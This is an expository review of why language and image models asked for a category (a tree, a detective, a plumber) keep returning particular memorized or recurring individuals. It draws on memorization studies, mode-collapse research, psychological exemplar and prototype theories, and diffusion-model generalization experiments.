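# Why generative models asked for a category return particular memorized individuals

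## What a category request is and what can come back

Most image generators draw Nintendo's Mario when prompted with "video game plumber" (He, Huang and colleagues, *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, 2024). In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) told 105 language models to name a tree in one word, and 95 percent of the answers were "oak". In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four language models for a total of 20,000 stories. Half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

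Each of these is a category request, a prompt that names or describes a kind of thing and lets the model choose the member. "Draw Mario" and "name the capital of France" are not category requests, because the prompt already fixes the answer. A category request has many right answers, so "oak" being correct doesn't explain why it came back so often.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people hold a category in mind as a collection of remembered instances (exemplar models) or as a summary of its usual features (a prototype). The three results do not all clearly support exemplar models, because only Mario is plainly a remembered instance, a particular character whom somebody drew long before the generative model existed. An oak is a kind of tree, and the answer "oak" does not refer to a particular one. Elias does not come from a famous book that would explain the choice, and the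 name is uncommon both in published novels and in the training data that Hamilton and Mimno could search.

### Five outcomes and how to tell them apart

A language model asked for a short story about a detective could return a copy, a known individual, or the most typical kind of detective. A copy reproduces one training item almost exactly, as when the model produces the opening of a Sherlock Holmes story nearly word for word. A known individual is a recognizable person or character in a new text or picture, such as Holmes solving a new case in sentences nobody has written before. The most typical kind is a generic character who matches what most people would describe if asked for a detective, perhaps a tired man in a trench coat with an office in a large city.

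Or the story could be about a woman with an invented name, say Nora Vance. No reader has heard of her, and she seems original until another user makes the same request and also gets Nora Vance. A recurring invention is a made-up individual that models produce repeatedly even though it is rare in their training data. The user was presumably hoping for a novel member, a detective who belongs to the category and matches neither a training item nor a known individual.

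Close reading won't settle which of these has come back. On a single run, Nora Vance and a novel member look exactly alike.

Detecting a copy requires searching the training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) built a tool that looks up every stretch of a model's output in an index of everything the model trained on. The results depend heavily on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) must match to count as a copy. Sentences that the team had checked were absent from the training data still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and in one case 49. They also cite *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), in which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave the model OLMo 2 32B the start of various texts. It produced the correct next ten tokens about 24 percent as often for text outside its training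 data as for text in it. It produced the correct next fifty tokens 0.02 percent of the time for text outside the training data and 0.74 percent of the time for text in it. Fifty tokens is therefore a common threshold. The search is possible only where a developer has released the training data, and most have not.

A search of this kind would miss the new Holmes story, since its sentences are new. Characters, as He and colleagues point out, are more like general concepts and appear in many poses and sizes, so they test whether a viewer would recognize an existing character in the picture. They used GPT-4V to check for 50 popular characters, with 82.5 percent accuracy. The test only detects characters on the list, so a minor character from a forgotten comic would pass as new.

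To judge whether a model has returned the most typical kind, we can compare its output with what people say. *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing* describes category norms, which record how often people name each member when they list a category such as animals or flowers. The best-known set, published by Battig and Montague in 1969, contains the answers of 442 US students for 56 categories. Such norms don't cover details like a detective's trench coat, which would need a separate survey.

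Identifying a recurring invention takes repeated runs, preferably on several models, and a search of the training data to establish that the individual is rare there. No separate test exists for a novel member, so a result counts as novel when the other comparisons find nothing. A larger index, a longer list of characters or another thousand runs could always overturn that finding. The outcomes can also overlap, as when a word-for-word passage about Holmes is a copy that also contains a known individual. In such cases the stricter label, copy, is the useful one.

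### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model uses the text so far to assign a score to every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the following token. Early draws therefore constrain later ones, so that "Holmes" is almost certain after "Sherlock".

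Temperature is a setting that makes these odds steeper or flatter. If *s(w)* is the score of token *w* and *T* is the temperature, the formula in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides is

$$p_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, "all" in the example rises from 44 to 58 percent and "that" falls from 8 to 2 percent. At 2, "all" falls to 35 percent and "that" rises to 15. As *T* approaches zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. No temperature changes the order of the candidates, and moderate changes hardly matter when one candidate is far enough ahead. For example, a token with 99.9 percent against a single rival still has 99 percent at a temperature of 1.5. Experimenters also can't be sure that a hosting service will apply the temperature they request.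 When Parikh reran the census at temperature zero, 47 of the 105 models, as their hosting services delivered them, showed no change in how much their answers varied.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate that if each of fifty tokens has a 90 percent chance, the full passage comes out only about once in two hundred tries. A model that regularly reproduces a long passage must therefore give every token a probability close to 1. They argue that this almost never happens with training text unless the model has memorized it.

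Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that training pushes a model's probabilities toward those of the training corpus, where each passage's probability is its frequency and any new passage has a probability of zero. A model that matched the corpus perfectly would produce only copies, which suggests that copying is not a malfunction. New text is possible because the network can't match the corpus perfectly and because it represents similar contexts in similar ways, so what it learns in one context carries over to others it never encountered. The main puzzle is then why models copy some items and not others.

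Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, work differently. In training, a program mixes random noise ε into a clean picture *x*₀:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number *t* grows, the factor ᾱ shrinks and noise replaces more of the picture. The network learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture, the step number and the caption. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Different starting noise gives a different picture. Most systems also compute each prediction a second time without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two, a technique called guidance. Stronger guidance ties the picture more closely to the prompt but can reduce variety, according to *Efficient Fairness Auditing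 Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). Guidance may therefore be part of the reason an image generator keeps drawing the same plumber.

Developers turn a language model into an assistant in stages. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text; *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows one that treats an instruction as a passage to continue. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example answers. Next, preference training steers it toward answers that people or a scoring model prefer. In one version, a separate reward model learns to predict human judgements, and the language model is trained to score well with it. Another version, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes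 these stages in the same order, followed by a further round of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The institute has published the training data and a version of the model from each stage, which is why so much of the evidence about which stage introduces repetition comes from this family.

### Memorization, mode collapse and typicality

It is easy to run these three together, since a model that keeps returning Mario seems to show all of them at once.

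In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Memorization happens during training, whether or not the model ever outputs the copy. This definition suits newspaper articles better than characters, because a model may draw Mario correctly in a pose that no training picture has. This report therefore uses a broader definition, in which a model has memorized a training item or an individual if its weights store enough about it to reproduce it.

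In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many are equally valid. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) traces this to training that maximizes only expected reward, which gradually narrows a model to a few high-scoring responses even though others would score about as well. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models with their base model, while Parikh compares them with people, so a model could look collapsed by one standard and not by the other. Collapse is visible only across a large number of outputs. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that it persists for this reason, since each answer looks good by itself.

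Typicality refers primarily to how good an example of a category people judge a member to be, or how readily they name it.

Each can occur without the other two. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so well that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues recovered almost the whole book by giving it the first few words of the first chapter. But asking the model for a story won't necessarily produce the book. Barmina and colleagues measured the gap between what three other base models can reproduce and what they do reproduce. When the prompt was the first fifty tokens of a training document, 9 to 14 percent of outputs contained at least fifty consecutive tokens from the training data. When the prompts were everyday sentences, less than 1 percent did.

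The low figure does not apply in general. With no prompt at all, 41 percent of the OLMo 3 base model's outputs contained such a run, mostly from coding exercises and other code. Tuned assistants may also differ. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 15 percent of the text that popular chat models wrote for ordinary tasks, such as a letter or a tutorial, overlapped with snippets from the internet, far more than in human writing. But snippets are a looser standard than fifty-token runs, and the study compared the text with the web at large because the models' own training data was not available. A category request is more like an everyday sentence than the first page of a novel, so the figure below 1 percent is probably the better guide to how often such a request returns a long copy.

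Parikh's simplest prompt shows collapse without the others. When told to "pick a word", the 105 models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The answer is a single word, so it isn't a copied passage. It is also rare, ranking 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different words the models gave. Frequency is an imperfect measure of typicality, but it is hard to believe that nearly half of any group of people would choose "serendipity".

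The census has some cases of typicality without collapse, though they are less common. When people list occupations, 33 percent put "doctor" first, and "doctor" made up 32 percent of the models' answers.

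## How people invent new members of a category

Most psychological research on categories studies how people sort things, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar animal is a dog. Inventing a dog is a different task, and Jern and Kemp (2013) were apparently the first to test mathematical models of it, in *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation*. The two main theories of categories both come from research on sorting. Neither predicts what people will invent without an added assumption about how they produce an answer from memory, and this assumption matters about as much as the choice of theory.

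### Prototypes and exemplars

Wittgenstein used games to challenge the long-held philosophical view that the members of a category share a defining feature. Card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in overlapping ways, but no single feature is common to all of them. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) recounts how psychologists later turned from defining features to similarity.

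The prototype theory, which came first, holds that people store a prototype of each category and put a new thing in the category whose prototype it most resembles. This would explain why people whom Posner and Keele trained on distorted versions of dot patterns in 1968 could then sort the undistorted originals, which they had never seen. It would also explain Eleanor Rosch's finding in the 1970s that people reliably rank the members of everyday categories, rating a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985) reports that a member's typicality depends on its closeness to the average, how well it serves the category's purpose, and how often people think they have met it. The influence of frequency is hard to explain if people store only an average, since an average doesn't record how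 often each member turned up.

Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people do without prototypes and compare a new thing with all the instances they have stored. The best-known version is Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986, in which the similarity between two things falls exponentially with the distance between them. Conaway and Austerweil (2017), in *PACKER*, write it as

$$s(x_i,x_j)=\exp\Big(-c\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|\Big)$$

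Here *x*ᵢ is the new thing and *x*ⱼ a stored exemplar. Each *k* is a feature that varies, such as size or color, and *x*ᵢₖ is the new thing's value on it. The weight *w*ₖ is the share of attention that the feature gets, and the weights add up to 1. The number *c* sets how quickly similarity falls as things get further apart. To sort the new thing *x*, the model adds up its similarity to the stored members of category *A* and divides by its similarity to everything in memory:

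$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{j\in A}s(x,x_j)}{\sum_{j}s(x,x_j)}$$

Suppose an animal is one unit away from a single stored dog and three units away from each of two stored wolves. With *c* = 1, its similarity to the dog is 0.37 and its combined similarity to the wolves is 0.10, so the model classifies it as a dog 79 percent of the time. With *c* = 2, this rises to 96 percent. Every stored item contributes something, but similarity falls so steeply with distance that one or two near neighbors usually determine the classification.

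Storing instances preserves information that an average loses. Watermelons vary in size much more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between the usual sizes of the two is probably a watermelon. A prototype alone can't explain that judgement, because the sphere is equally far from both averages. Exemplar models also fitted people's answers better than prototype models did in many sorting experiments. Smith and Minda objected that more than 30 of those experiments used the same odd set of nine training items, described by four yes-or-no features. The set was so hard to learn that in one experiment only 36 of 96 participants sorted all nine items correctly within 32 attempts.

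Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, compared two kinds of category at successive stages of learning. For small categories that were hard to tell apart, the exemplar model fitted better almost from the start. For larger and more distinct ones, the prototype model fitted much better at first, but its advantage slowly shrank. Most everyday categories are of the larger kind. A textbook chapter, *Theories of Concept Representation*, adds that people spend little time studying individual squirrels or chairs, so it is doubtful that they store each one. This is a fair objection to exemplar models of people, but it has less force against an exemplar model of Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights hold nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel.

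### From sorting to inventing

Making a new member of a category takes more knowledge than recognizing one. Jern and Kemp show this with an example. If every Greek salad contains olives and no Caesar salad does, olives are enough to tell the two apart, but a bowl of olives is still a poor Greek salad. The generalized context model gives the probability of each label for a given item, whereas a request for a category member supplies the label and asks for an item.

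One remedy is to generate candidates at random and keep those that the sorting model scores highly. Jern and Kemp tried this on their own experiments, where each participant gave three answers. Matching those answers took about 16,000 random candidates in one experiment and 41,000 in another, and people are unlikely to consider that many.

Another remedy, which they call copy-and-tweak, is to retrieve one stored exemplar and change it a little. If the changes are random and follow a bell curve, this amounts to drawing from a distribution with a bump on every stored item:

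$$p(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}N(x;\,x_j,\,h^2)$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of exemplars, *N* is a bell curve centered on exemplar *x*ⱼ, and *h* is the typical size of a change. When *h* is small, everything the model produces is close to a stored exemplar.

On the sampling account, which Jern and Kemp favor, a learner first estimates how the members of a category are distributed and then draws a new one from that estimate. In the simplest case, the estimate is a single bell curve. Suppose a person has met two members of a category, one of size 2 and one of size 8, so the prototype has size 5. Copy-and-tweak with small changes would give sizes near 2 and near 8 and almost never 5. Sampling from a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 would give a size between 4 and 6 about a quarter of the time, although the person has never met a member of that size.

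Memory can combine many exemplars at once, whereas copy-and-tweak assumes that people retrieve one at a time. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, describes MINERVA 2, a simulation that stores a separate trace of every experience and no summaries. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue, and the simulation returns their summed content. When the cue is a category's name, the result is a prototype, which may match none of the stored exemplars. The simulation returns a particular individual only when one trace contributes far more to the sum than the others.

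That can happen quite easily if some exemplars are in memory more often than others. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a model fitted to data. A memory holds ten members of a category, one of them stored 50 times and the other nine stored 5 times each. If *n*ᵢ is the number of times that member *i* is stored, let the chance of retrieving it be

$$p_i=\frac{n_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j n_j^{\beta}}$$

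With β = 1, retrieval is proportional to frequency, so the favorite is retrieved 50 times in 95, or 53 percent of the time. Squaring the weights (β = 2) raises this to 92 percent, and cubing them raises it to 99, so even moderate sharpening nearly eliminates the other nine. In a language model whose probabilities matched these counts, squaring would be equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5.

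### Imagined animals, viruses and crystals

In 1994 Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw animals that might live on another planet. Most drew creatures with eyes and legs. Conaway and Austerweil point out that people also combined features as they occur on Earth, so feathers tended to go with wings. Ward proposed that people take the path of least resistance, thinking of a known animal and altering it. Jern and Kemp later formalized this idea as copy-and-tweak.

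In a later version of the experiment, 71 students drew an alien animal and then wrote down what had influenced them, because the drawings alone don't show which animals people started from. Another 30 students listed the first 20 animals they could think of. Of the 71, 45 mentioned particular Earth animals, mostly ones the other group had listed often and early. An animal's use in the drawings had a correlation of 0.68 with how easily it was recalled, and about zero with how good an example of an animal people judged it to be. Typicality as this report defines it covers both measures, but only ease of recall predicted what people built on here.

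Humans were an exception. Only one of the 30 students listed "human" as an animal, but 12 of the 71 based their alien on a human, more than on any other creature. What comes to mind evidently depends on the task as well as the category. When asked to invent a fruit, 66 percent of participants reported starting from a known one, compared with 48 percent of those told to use their wildest imagination and not feel bound by fruit on Earth. These findings all rest on what people said afterwards about their own thinking, and a sizable minority named no particular source. Still, if people worked purely from a prototype, it is not obvious why ease of recall would matter and typicality would not.

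Jern and Kemp designed a task in which copying and sampling would give different answers. Thirty students studied eight cards, each showing the "genome" of a flu virus as four letters in a circle. The letters came in fixed pairs. In one condition, one pair filled the top and bottom positions and another filled the left and right. Each of these two sets of positions had four possible pairs, which made sixteen combinations, and the cards showed half of them. The students then guessed three more viruses that were likely to appear but were not on the cards. Copying a card and changing one letter would break up a pair, but students who had learned the pairs could recombine them.

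The letters could be arranged in about 65,000 ways, but 57 percent of the students' answers were among the eight combinations of intact pairs they had not yet seen, and those eight were the most common answers. Some students wrote on graphics tablets that recorded the order of the letters. In 77 percent of their answers they finished one pair before starting the other, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. With another thirty students, Jern and Kemp made some pairs more frequent than others. The most common answer was then a new card that combined the most frequent pair for each position.

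The experiment is weaker evidence against exemplar models than it looks. Its instructions banned repeating a card, which an ordinary category request does not, so it doesn't show how often people would have returned a stored item if they could. Many students also produced no valid combination. Jern and Kemp acknowledge that a copy-and-tweak model that swapped whole pairs would fit the answers, though they would count it as a version of sampling. The experiment does rule out a memory of whole cards with no knowledge of their parts.

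In their other two experiments, students invented a whole category rather than a single member. Twenty-two students saw two types of crystal, with four examples of each, and invented six crystals of a third type. The longer example crystals had stronger color in one condition and weaker color in another. The invented crystals kept the pattern, with average correlations between length and color strength of 0.70 and −0.71. Another 23 students had to invent crystals in a range of lengths that none of the examples had, and most still kept the pattern. They could have done this by shifting an entire remembered type a long way along the scale, but that is a large change to call a "tweak". It seems more likely that the students had learned the relation between length and color.

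PACKER, Conaway and Austerweil's model, adds something that both copy-and-tweak and Jern and Kemp's sampling model lack, namely that people want a new category to differ from the ones they already know. It scores each candidate *y* by its similarity to stored exemplars and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$a(y)=\sum_j f(x_j)\,s(y,x_j),\qquad p(y)=\frac{e^{\theta a(y)}}{\sum_i e^{\theta a(y_i)}}$$

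The similarity *s* is the one in Nosofsky's model. For exemplars of the category under construction, *f* equals γ, a number between 0 and 1, and these exemplars attract new items. For exemplars of other categories, *f* equals γ − 1, which is negative unless γ is 1, so these exemplars repel new items. Setting γ to 1 removes the repulsion and reduces the model to copy-and-tweak. θ sets how strongly the model favors the highest-scoring candidates, much like β in the illustration above.

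To test this, Conaway and Austerweil taught 122 people an "Alpha" category of squares that varied in size and shade. On a grid of size against shade, the Alphas formed a cluster in the middle for half of the participants and at the bottom for the other half. Everyone then made four members of a new "Beta" category. Of the 61 people whose Alphas were in the middle, 46 put at least one Beta in the bottom row, compared with 24 of the 61 whose Alphas were near it. People most often made the squares furthest from the Alphas. PACKER fitted the answers clearly better than the other two models. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 3474, compared with 3914 for copy-and-tweak and 3972 for hierarchical sampling. The best-fitting value of γ was 0.47, so attraction and repulsion were about equally strong.

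So an exemplar model can handle invention when it includes contrast. But people in this task were specifically asked for something new. Someone who simply asks for an animal hasn't asked for one unlike all known animals, so the request gives a model little reason to move away from what it has stored.

### Invented adjectives and a language model

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) also applied Nosofsky's model to a language model. They studied how GPT-J, an open model with public training data, turns adjectives into nouns, which English mostly does by adding *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives ending in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but those in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either.

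Hofmann and colleagues generated 50 invented adjectives for each of these four endings, such as "friquish" and "pepulative", and checked that none of them occurred in the training data. They then used twelve different prompts to measure which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability. They also fitted an exemplar model, the generalized context model, and a rule-learning model to the same training data. For the regular endings, both models matched GPT-J equally well, so the results didn't favor either one. For *-ous*, the best exemplar model's predictions matched GPT-J's 70 percent of the time and the best rule model's 66 percent. For *-ive*, the figures were 69 and 66 percent, and that difference was not statistically significant.

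The best exemplar model counted every occurrence of a word in the training data, and a version that counted each different word only once did worse. For "pepulative", most of the different words with similar endings take *-ity*, but some of its closest neighbors are very common *-ness* words. "Manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training data and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J chose *-ness*, as did the model that counted every occurrence. Hofmann and colleagues say that people generalize from the number of different words. If that difference holds more widely, repetition should affect language models more than it affects people.

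They also tested GPT-J on 48,995 real adjectives, and its choice matched the more frequent noun in the training data 89.5 percent of the time. It did well even for adjectives in *-ive*, where the ending doesn't reliably predict the noun, which suggests that it stores many individual words. Individual word frequencies also affected its preferences for regular adjectives, which a rule would not produce.

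Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by similarity to stored exemplars rather than by rules. The frequency effects are good evidence for that. The results on invented adjectives are less decisive than the conclusion suggests, since random guessing would match GPT-J half the time and the best exemplar model still misses about three answers in ten. The task is also a choice between two endings for a given word, which is closer to sorting than to an open request to invent a story or a plumber.

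### How many stored points make a prototype?

Zubek and Kuncheva doubt that prototype and exemplar theories ever differed much. Both represent a category by points in a space of features and compare new things with those points. A prototype model uses one point for each category and an exemplar model uses one for each instance, but a model could also use a number in between.

Several models fall between prototype and exemplar models. *SUSTAIN*, by Love, Medin and Gureckis, describes a network that starts with a simple category structure and adds a new cluster after a surprising event, such as learning that a bat is a mammal and not a bird. *Cobweb* (2024) tests a model that arranges what it learns in a hierarchy. The model's predictions range from prototype-like to exemplar-like, depending on which level of the hierarchy they come from.

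The sampling account also overlaps with the others. Shi, Feldman and Griffiths, in *Performing Bayesian Inference with Exemplar Models*, prove that averaging over stored exemplars, weighted by similarity, approximates a calculation with a full probability distribution. One of their simulations reproduced people's tendency to hear speech sounds near the middle of a vowel category as more alike than they are. Ten stored sounds were enough to show the effect, and fifty closely matched the human data. Copy-and-tweak is similarly flexible, because its separate bumps merge into one broad hill as *h*, the size of the changes, increases.

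The objection is mathematically correct, so no single output can prove one theory and refute the others. But the number of points and how far the outputs are from them still affect what is produced. An average of a thousand plumbers has no particular letter on its cap. A detail as specific as that letter is preserved only if something in memory stays close to one individual, so such details are the best thing to look for.

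### Five predictions

These predictions assume that one exemplar dominates retrieval and appears in the output with little change. An exemplar model that sums its traces, such as MINERVA 2, would behave like a prototype model instead.

1. **Outputs lie close to particular stored items.** A prototype model would give something near the center of the category, possibly unlike anything in the training data. On the sampling account outputs spread across the category, including the gaps between known members.

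2. **Repetition raises an item's chance of coming back.** With any sharpening, its share of the outputs grows faster than its share of the data. Repetition would also shift a prototype toward the repeated item, but the output would remain a blend. A sampler would use the item's features more often and recombine them, as the students did with the letter pairs.

3. **Narrower cues return one individual.** Each added detail lowers the similarity of most exemplars to the cue until one is far ahead. A prototype model would produce the summary of a narrower category. A sampler would keep varying whatever the cue leaves open. The test means something only if other members would also fit the description.

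4. **Details that nobody requested come along.** Retrieving a whole exemplar brings its accidental features with it, such as the color of a character's gloves. A prototype includes only what most members share. In a sampler's output such details would differ from one draw to the next, except where the category itself links them, as it links feathers to wings.

5. **Excluding the first choice yields the next strongest.** The replacement should be another recognizable individual, and the same one on most tries if it is well ahead of the rest. A prototype model has no runner-up and could only return its summary without the excluded features. A sampler would go on drawing from the rest of the category, with no reason to settle on a second favorite.

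## Image models trained on few pictures and on many

Diffusion models are convenient for testing these predictions because the perfect solution to their training task has an exact formula, which is an exemplar model. A network that reached this solution would compare its input with every training picture. Like a language model that matched its corpus perfectly, it could return only copies of its training data.

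### The perfect solution

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a picture, which is equivalent to estimating the clean picture *x* from the noisy input

$$y=x+\sigma\epsilon$$

where σ is the strength of the noise. (This is the earlier mixing formula divided through by √ᾱ, with σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ.) The penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and the true picture.

Suppose the training set contains *N* equally likely pictures. Any of them could have produced a given *y*, though those that resemble it are likelier sources. If *w*ᵢ is the probability that *y* came from picture *x*ᵢ, an estimate *m* has an expected penalty of

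$$\sum_i w_i\,\lVert m-x_i\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *m* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so the best estimate is a weighted average of the training pictures. Bayes' rule supplies the weights. The noise follows a bell curve, so the chance of getting *y* from *x*ᵢ falls steeply with the distance between them, and the equal starting probabilities cancel. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write the result as

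$$m_\sigma(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

Each weight is the input's similarity to one stored picture divided by the sum of its similarities to all of them, much as in Nosofsky's generalized context model. But the formula returns the combined content of the stored pictures instead of a category label, which makes it closer to MINERVA 2.

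For a small example, let the stored "pictures" be the numbers 0, 3 and 9, and let the input be 7.

| Noise σ | Weight on 0 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 9 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 34% | 34% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 5% | 32% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 9.0 |

When the noise is strong, the input gives almost no information about which number it came from, so the estimate is close to 4, the average of all three numbers and in effect a prototype. When the noise is weak, the estimate is the nearest stored number. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) derive both limits for any training set in *Beyond Sample Copying*.

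In the table the input stays at 7, but during generation each step moves it toward the estimate as σ falls. An input of 7 at σ = 20 would move to about 4.5 at σ = 3, then to 3.9 at σ = 1, and finally to 3, which is a stored number but not the one closest to 7.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why generation always ends on a stored picture. The closer the input gets to a stored picture, the more weight that picture receives, and the more strongly the next step pulls the input toward it. Over many random starts, each of the *N* pictures comes back equally often, so a picture stored twice would come back twice as often. The noisy inputs follow the copy-and-tweak formula exactly, with σ as the size of the change, and generation shrinks that change to zero.

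Kamb and Ganguli point out that a diffusion model can therefore produce original images only by failing at its training task. That failure alone doesn't explain why the original images look like faces and bedrooms rather than incoherent blurs.

### Two networks with no pictures in common

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that much of the later work tries to explain. They took pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, shrank them to 80 by 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. They then trained pairs of networks that had the same design and 7.6 million parameters each, but no training pictures in common. The training sets ranged from 1 to 100,000 pictures per network, and both networks in a pair generated faces from the same starting noise.

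With 1 to 100 pictures, each network returned near-exact copies of pictures in its own training set, so the two networks' outputs differed. With 1,000 pictures, the outputs still resembled particular training pictures but were distorted in places. With 100,000 pictures, the two networks produced almost the same face, which didn't resemble any picture in either set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pictures have the same pattern of pixel values. As the training sets grew, the two networks' outputs became more similar to each other and less similar to their closest training pictures. Networks trained on small sets also removed noise far better from their training pictures than from new ones, but with 100,000 training pictures this difference disappeared at every noise level.

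These results are hard to reconcile with retrieval of whole pictures, because the two networks were trained on sets with no pictures in common. Their agreement must come from what the sets share, such as the general distribution of faces, and from the networks' common design. From some starting noise, however, the networks began alike, diverged about halfway through, and ended on different faces.

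The experiment also shows only that the networks stopped returning copies of their training pictures. It can't rule out that they still returned people who appear in those pictures. Cosine similarity measures how alike two pictures are, not whether they show the same person, and the filter for near-duplicates would probably miss two different photographs of the same actor.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found this shift with photographs of bedrooms and with a second type of network. A network trained on 100 bedroom photographs produced images that combined patches from several of them. Larger pictures required more training data, but the amount needed rose more slowly than the number of pixels.

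Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, replicated the result and extended it to two other training objectives. They also found that when a picture was almost finished, two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 pictures made much less similar corrections, with a similarity of only 0.55 at the weakest noise tested. The networks had evidently learned the same broad structure of a face but not the same fine detail.

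In another of their tests, they had a network trained on only 10 pictures clean a slightly noisy picture, added fresh noise to the result, and had the network clean it again. For training pictures, the noise moved the picture by an average distance of 8.1, yet the two cleaned versions were only about 0.3 apart. When the starting picture was not in the training set, the first pass took it far from the original, apparently to a stored training picture, and the second pass returned it to the same place. The network trained on 100,000 pictures did not pull pictures to fixed points in this way. The test is very direct evidence of stored training pictures, but only for a training set of 10.

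### Capacity and training time

A network may have room for only so many pictures, which would explain why larger networks keep copying at larger training set sizes. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that when the training set doubled from 512 to 1,024 images, the share of new outputs rose from 34 to 100 percent for one network but only from 17 to 84 percent for a larger one. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats the network as an associative memory, which restores a stored pattern from a damaged version. It describes "spurious" outputs that multiply and then disappear at the boundary between copying and generalizing. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, these outputs peaked at 2,568 training pictures for a smaller network and 5,862 for a larger one.

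Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a numerical prediction in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They compare two idealized solutions to the training task: the best denoiser for the true distribution of the data, and one that stores as many training items as its capacity allows. They hypothesize that a trained model will start to copy at the capacity where the second solution's training loss drops below the first's. In tests on artificial data drawn from overlapping bell curves, they predicted with very little error the model size at which copying took over. Results were similar on artificial data that looked more like images. The same calculation can't be done for real photographs, because nobody knows their true distribution.

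Capacity can't be the full explanation, because a network with enough capacity to copy often doesn't. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a network with 4 million parameters on sets of between 128 and 32,768 faces. They counted an output as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training picture as from the second nearest. The network took about 100,000 training steps to produce good faces, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after about 300 steps for every picture in the set, which would be around 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and 9 million for 30,000. If training stops after the faces become good but before copying begins, the network produces new faces, even though it would have produced copies with more training.

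Larger training sets delay copying even when each picture comes up as often as it would in a smaller set. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by having the network process the full set at every step, and the delay still grew in proportion to the size of the set. They suggest that the perfect solution has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the individual pictures. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* supports this explanation with a proof that a rough solution can capture the overall shape of the data from far fewer examples than the fine detail requires.

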